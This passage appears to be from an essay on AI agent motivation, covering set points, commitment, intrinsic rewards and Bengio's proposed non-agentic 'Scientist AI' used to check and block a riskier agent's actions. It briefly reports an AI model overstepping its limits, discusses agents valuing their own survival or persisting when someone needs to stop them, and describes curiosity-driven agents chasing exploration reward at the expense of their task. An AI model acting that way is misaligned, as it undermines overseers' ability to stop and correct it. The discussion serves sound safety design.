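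This objection applies to needs that concern the agent itself. An agent that keeps a greenhouse between 18 and 24 degrees has a satiable aim but no needs of its own, and its owner can replace it with another agent that does the same job. It therefore seems that software agents, at least, can have much of the benefit of set points without valuing their own survival. A drone that monitors its battery is an intermediate case, and its designer can give an instruction to land priority over the need for charge.

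Commitment also has both benefits and risks. A person absorbed in a goal pays less attention to alternatives, which is useful for writing a report but dangerous in an agent that somebody may need to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits without any mechanism copied from the brain, so the danger doesn't come only from imitation. Still, an engineer who models an agent's persistence on that of humans would add a known bias towards going on too long. It would be safer to make the agent resist random distractions but drop its goal as soon as the user tells it to, a distinction that humans had no evolutionary pressure to develop.

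An agent that sets its own goals may learn skills that nobody thought to ask for, but its designers can't list in advance everything it will pursue. Even a simple internal motive can displace the purpose it was meant to serve. *Minding Motivation*, by Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, examines game-playing agents that get extra reward for exploring, and describes how they may pursue that reward at the expense of the game. The harm in a game is limited to a lower score, but a curiosity-driven agent that can spend money could do more damage.

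Some researchers would avoid the problem by building systems with no goals of their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would form theories to explain what has been observed, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate its own uncertainty. The system would take no actions, but people could ask it what a plan was likely to do, or use it to check the actions of a less trustworthy agent and block the risky ones.

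Such a system would need neither set points nor commitment, since it would have nothing to pursue. It would be hard to keep it that way, because anyone who repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve some end, and then carries out the answer, makes it part of an agent whose goal comes from outside. Language models changed in much the same way when developers connected text predictors to tools and gave them tasks. People also pay for agents because they finish jobs without step-by-step supervision, so a system that only answers questions will have to compete with them.
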